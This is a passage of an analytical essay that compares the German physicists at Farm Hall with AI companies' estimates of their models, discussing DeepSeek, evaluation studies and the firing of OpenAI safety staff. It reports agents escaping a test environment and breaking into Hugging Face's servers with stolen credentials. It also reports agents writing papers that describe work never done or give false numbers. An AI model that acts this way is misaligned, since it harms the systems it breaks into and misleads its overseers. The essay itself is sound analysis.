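It matters a good deal which cause led to the wrong estimates at Farm Hall, because AI companies do not share all of the possible causes.

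### How far AI companies resemble Farm Hall

| | The German physicists | AI companies | Likely effect on the builders' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they were judging | A bomb nobody had built | Models that staff can test | Smaller errors about present abilities |
| News of rivals | Almost none for years | Rival products every few months | Mistakes about released rivals do not last long |
| Private knowledge | Their own reactor experiments | Their own unreleased models | Builders know more than the public, but not what rivals are holding back |
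| Money | Small budgets, and fear of failing at something large | Investment that depends on high expectations | Pressure to overestimate |
| Secrecy | Military | Partly secret results | Outsiders cannot correct mistakes |

The most important difference is that AI builders have a working system they can test. In November 2026, OpenAI published results for AI agents working on its own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They completed 79 percent of the checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, which means running a trained model. An OpenAI manager who thinks that agents are good at everything, or useless, can check that view against the results for each kind of work. The German group had no comparable results to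 check its estimates against.

Such tests measure only the model a company already has, and they leave out some of the quantities on which its precautions depend. One of these is how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research as a whole. It resembles the critical mass because the company has published an estimate without explaining how it got there. The third premise is therefore false for much of what builders say about current models, but more plausible for what they say about future models or about effects that are hard to measure.

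Testing can also mislead builders in a way that had no equivalent in 1945, because an AI agent usually writes the report on its own work. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a test in which scientists at American national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for extending their own work, and conditions that a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent had described work it never did or given numbers that contradicted its own records. A builder who skimmed those papers would have thought the agents much better than they were.

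Because AI companies keep their unreleased models secret, an Anthropic researcher is an insider only on Anthropic's models and not on OpenAI's, much as Heisenberg was an insider on German reactors but not American ones. But once OpenAI releases a model, the researcher can try it the same day. Heisenberg had no such way to test his beliefs about the Americans, so his mistake could last for years.

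### Whether staff can disagree

A wrong estimate lasts longer if the people who notice the mistake keep quiet. Bagge said German physicists would have lost their heads if they had asked for ten billion marks and failed. Nobody at an AI company faces anything comparable, but people can also keep quiet to protect their jobs. OpenAI's dismissal of three members of its safety team, which became public at the start of October 2026, led to an open dispute about whether its staff still felt free to disagree.

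The dispute followed a security incident. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Two of the three people fired, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

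OpenAI says that an inquiry found the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

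Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had been given that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, and wrote that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past".

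These accounts are partly compatible, because a company can sincerely object to what an employee told an outside evaluator while the employee believes he was doing his job. Without the details, outsiders cannot decide between them. The letter also expressed a fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. That has not happened, and in November OpenAI chose METR as one of its embedded assessors.

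For anyone who relies on OpenAI's estimates, the effect on the remaining staff matters more than the reason for the dismissals. Even a justified dismissal can discourage dissent if colleagues do not know what the offence was. The three say that current employees are afraid to speak, but they are parties to the dispute, and there seems to be no independent evidence of how common this fear is. It is also unclear whether such fear would make the company's estimates too high or too low. If it silences people who think a model is more dangerous than the company admits, the company will tend to underestimate the model. But it could also silence people who think a model is less capable than advertised, which would have the opposite effect.

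### Whether the errors should run the same way

The fourth premise is the weakest. Heisenberg is a counterexample, because he built his last reactor in the same isolation and with the same limited resources, yet he overestimated how close it had come to working.

Someone who hasn't worked out a quantity may overestimate or underestimate what their field can do, because they fall back on whatever guess is common among colleagues. Before the war, physicists commonly guessed that the critical mass was tons, which made a bomb look impossible. In an AI company, the common guess may well be that the next model will be able to do the job, and a researcher who had never checked would then overestimate what the model could do.

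The premise is more plausible when insiders judge their rivals. People who ask only whether they could do something themselves will miss a rival's advantages, as the Germans did. A rich company can make a similar mistake about a poorer rival by assuming that whatever was expensive for the company must be expensive for everyone.

### What American companies made of DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek, backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer Capital Management, released R1, a cheaper rival to American companies' AI models, and let anyone download it. Ball (2025) notes in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* that R1 was the first model to publicly match o1, OpenAI's best model for step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had not yet done so.

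Meta's reaction looks most like surprise. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Meta is reportedly scrambling 'war rooms' of engineers*, relays a report by The Information that Meta set up four teams to study DeepSeek. Two were to find out how DeepSeek had cut its costs, one was to find out what data it had used, and the fourth was to consider how to restructure Meta's Llama models. Mathew Oldham, Meta's director of AI infrastructure, had reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's model might outperform even the next version of Llama. Meta replied that it regularly evaluated all competitive models.

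The report about Meta depends on anonymous employees, and a company may study a rival closely without having underestimated it. Still, Meta would hardly have needed two teams to explain DeepSeek's costs if it had expected them. The fear about Llama also concerned a model that Meta had not yet released, so at least one insider with private knowledge of Meta's work thought DeepSeek might be ahead.

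Sam Altman's case is better known but less clear. In 2023 he told an audience in India that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", the large general models on which other products are built. After R1 came out, critics quoted this as a failed prediction. But according to Windows Central, the exchange was about start-ups with around $10 million, and Altman added that it was "your job to try anyway".

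DeepSeek said the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, cost just under $6 million. That figure left out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek also had a hedge fund behind it, so it was not the kind of start-up Altman had in mind. Storyboard18 reports that when Altman returned to India in February 2025, he said his remark had perhaps been taken out of context and that staying at the frontier was still expensive. R1 does not refute that. His original remark sounded too confident, but he had an obvious interest in discouraging competitors, so it may not show what he really expected.

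Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that DeepSeek should have surprised nobody who followed the field. Data Center Dynamics quotes his estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability fell by a factor of about four each year, and that V3's lag behind the best American models was worth another factor of two. Together these make a factor of eight, so a model that cost an eighth as much to train as American models of a year earlier would be "totally 'on trend'". He thought DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older at a much lower cost, though BGR quotes him as saying that the savings were nowhere near as large as people had suggested. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he blamed the shock on people who had missed the earlier steps and associated China with cheap goods.

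Amodei gives the inputs to this estimate, so others can dispute them. But he published it after V3's release, while arguing for tighter American controls on chip exports to China, so it does not show that Anthropic had predicted a Chinese model as good as V3 by the end of 2024. It also accounts for V3 better than for R1, which matched a model that OpenAI had first previewed only about four months earlier.

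A year later Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that Chinese models might be "only a matter of months behind". He also said that they were closer than people had expected one or two years before (Gülen 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*). He had no apparent reason to flatter his rivals, though he did not say who had expected a larger gap. The evidence suggests that at least some insiders had underestimated DeepSeek, but only by months, whereas the Germans misjudged the Americans by years.

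The correction was quick. Within about a week of R1's release, Altman had called it impressive and promised to bring some of OpenAI's own releases forward. Days later he said the company was on the wrong side of history and needed a new open-source strategy, according to the headline of Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). The American engineers also had more evidence than the physicists at Farm Hall did after the bulletin, because they could download R1 and examine it.

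### The predictions against the record

If AI builders repeat the errors made at Farm Hall, five things should be true of them. The table compares each with the record so far.

| Prediction | Verdict | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are larger for quantities nobody has tested | Borne out | Forecasters came very close on two benchmarks a year ahead, but experts expected AI to save programmers 38 percent of their time when it cost them 19 percent |
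| Insiders underestimate rivals | Borne out, weakly | Meta's alarm at DeepSeek and Hassabis's remark, against Amodei's view that it was on trend |
| They correct themselves quickly after an existence proof | Borne out | Meta and OpenAI reacted to R1 within days |
| Their confidence does not depend on the work they have done | Untested | Few insiders give probabilities, and nobody has compared these with the work behind them |
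| Their errors are always on the low side | Contradicted | Amodei expected AI to write 90 percent of code too soon, and programmers thought AI had saved them time when it had not |

The first verdict is the most useful but less certain than it looks. Most of the people who forecast the benchmarks were not company staff, and the trial of programmers was small and used models that are now old. The verdict also compares tests that had a visible trend with a quantity that had none, so the trend may explain the difference just as well as the testing does.

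The three verdicts of "borne out" also give the argument little support, because almost any theory of expert judgement would predict larger errors about untested quantities and a quick change of mind when a rival's product appears. The prediction that failed, that insiders always underestimate what their field can do, is the only one that would distinguish the Farm Hall argument from those theories.

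A single overestimate refutes the claim that insiders always underestimate what their field can do. The weaker claim that they usually do so fits several forecasts of what models alone can do, but not estimates of how much models help people. Predictions based on benchmarks can also be too high. Naam compared the task lengths in the *AI 2027* scenario with those that OpenAI and Google had measured on their own work, at an 80 percent success rate. Those in the scenario were 111 and 114 times as long, and OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied. The scenario's forecasters worked outside the companies, so this is more a reason for caution about extrapolating from benchmarks than evidence about insiders' judgement.

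The prediction about confidence would be fairly easy to test. A company could ask its staff to give a range for some unpublished result and say whether they had calculated, remembered or guessed it. The company would have Heisenberg's problem if the ranges for guesses were as narrow as those for calculations.

### Work that can be checked and work that cannot

Some kinds of work are easier to test than others. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think most tests of whether it can automate AI research cover only the verifiable side. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) gives a likely reason for such a gap. Reinforcement learning has driven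 progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is hard to define.

The main evidence Kapoor and colleagues cite comes from a paper all three co-wrote, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). In it, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

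The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents proposed ideas close to the authors' own, then tested them on small datasets, some of which they had made up. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the credit unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults along the way, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

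Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach after months on the same question. Newer models have since replaced the two tested. Most importantly, an experiment done at one time can show that there was a gap in the summer of 2026, but not that the gap is growing.

Open-ended tasks also differ from long, messy ones. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), from the same research project, reports that an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The agent needed only one human intervention, an avoidable one, after it forgot where some credentials were. The work had many steps, but it was clear at the end whether the app was in the store.

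A task isn't necessarily easy for AI just because its result can be checked, either. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The published method's improvement was easy to measure, but the best agents achieved only 15 percent of it, despite running experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. OpenAI's agents also failed three-quarters of the complex inference tasks, although code is usually easier to check than an argument. Knowing whether a result can be checked is more useful for deciding how far to trust an estimate than for predicting whether AI can do the work.

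Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, responds to views like that of Kapoor and colleagues. He argues that people confuse AI being worse at something with AI not improving at it. He finds rapid progress almost everywhere he looks, and thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. But he says a few abilities, such as research taste and creative writing, may be improving more slowly.

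The two views could both be right. Suppose that the longest checkable task a model can do takes a person 27 hours, that this length doubles every 3.6 months, and that open-ended work follows the same path two years behind. The longest open-ended task would then take a person about 16 minutes. After another 3.6 months, the figures would be 54 hours and 32 minutes. The gap would have doubled from about 27 hours to about 53, as Kapoor and colleagues' "growing chasm" suggests, but open-ended work would still be two years behind, as Todd thinks. These figures for open-ended work are hypothetical, because nobody has measured it in this way.

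The two views still imply different advice for a company. If Todd is right, a model's failure at open-ended research today is a poor reason to put off precautions for more than a year or two. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a company that extrapolates from coding benchmarks will expect automated research too soon. METR found that AI designs for new tests went from clearly below its standard to borderline within a year, which gives Todd's view some support, but the finding concerns only one kind of task.

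For now, builders deserve the most trust when they report how a current model did on checkable work, because anyone who reruns the test can soon find a mistake. Trust in their reports on open-ended work should depend on who graded the work, how many examples were graded, and whether the graders relied on the agent's own account of what it had done. Builders deserve the least trust when they forecast open-ended work a year or more ahead, whether they predict success or failure, because nobody yet has a record of such forecasts to judge them by.
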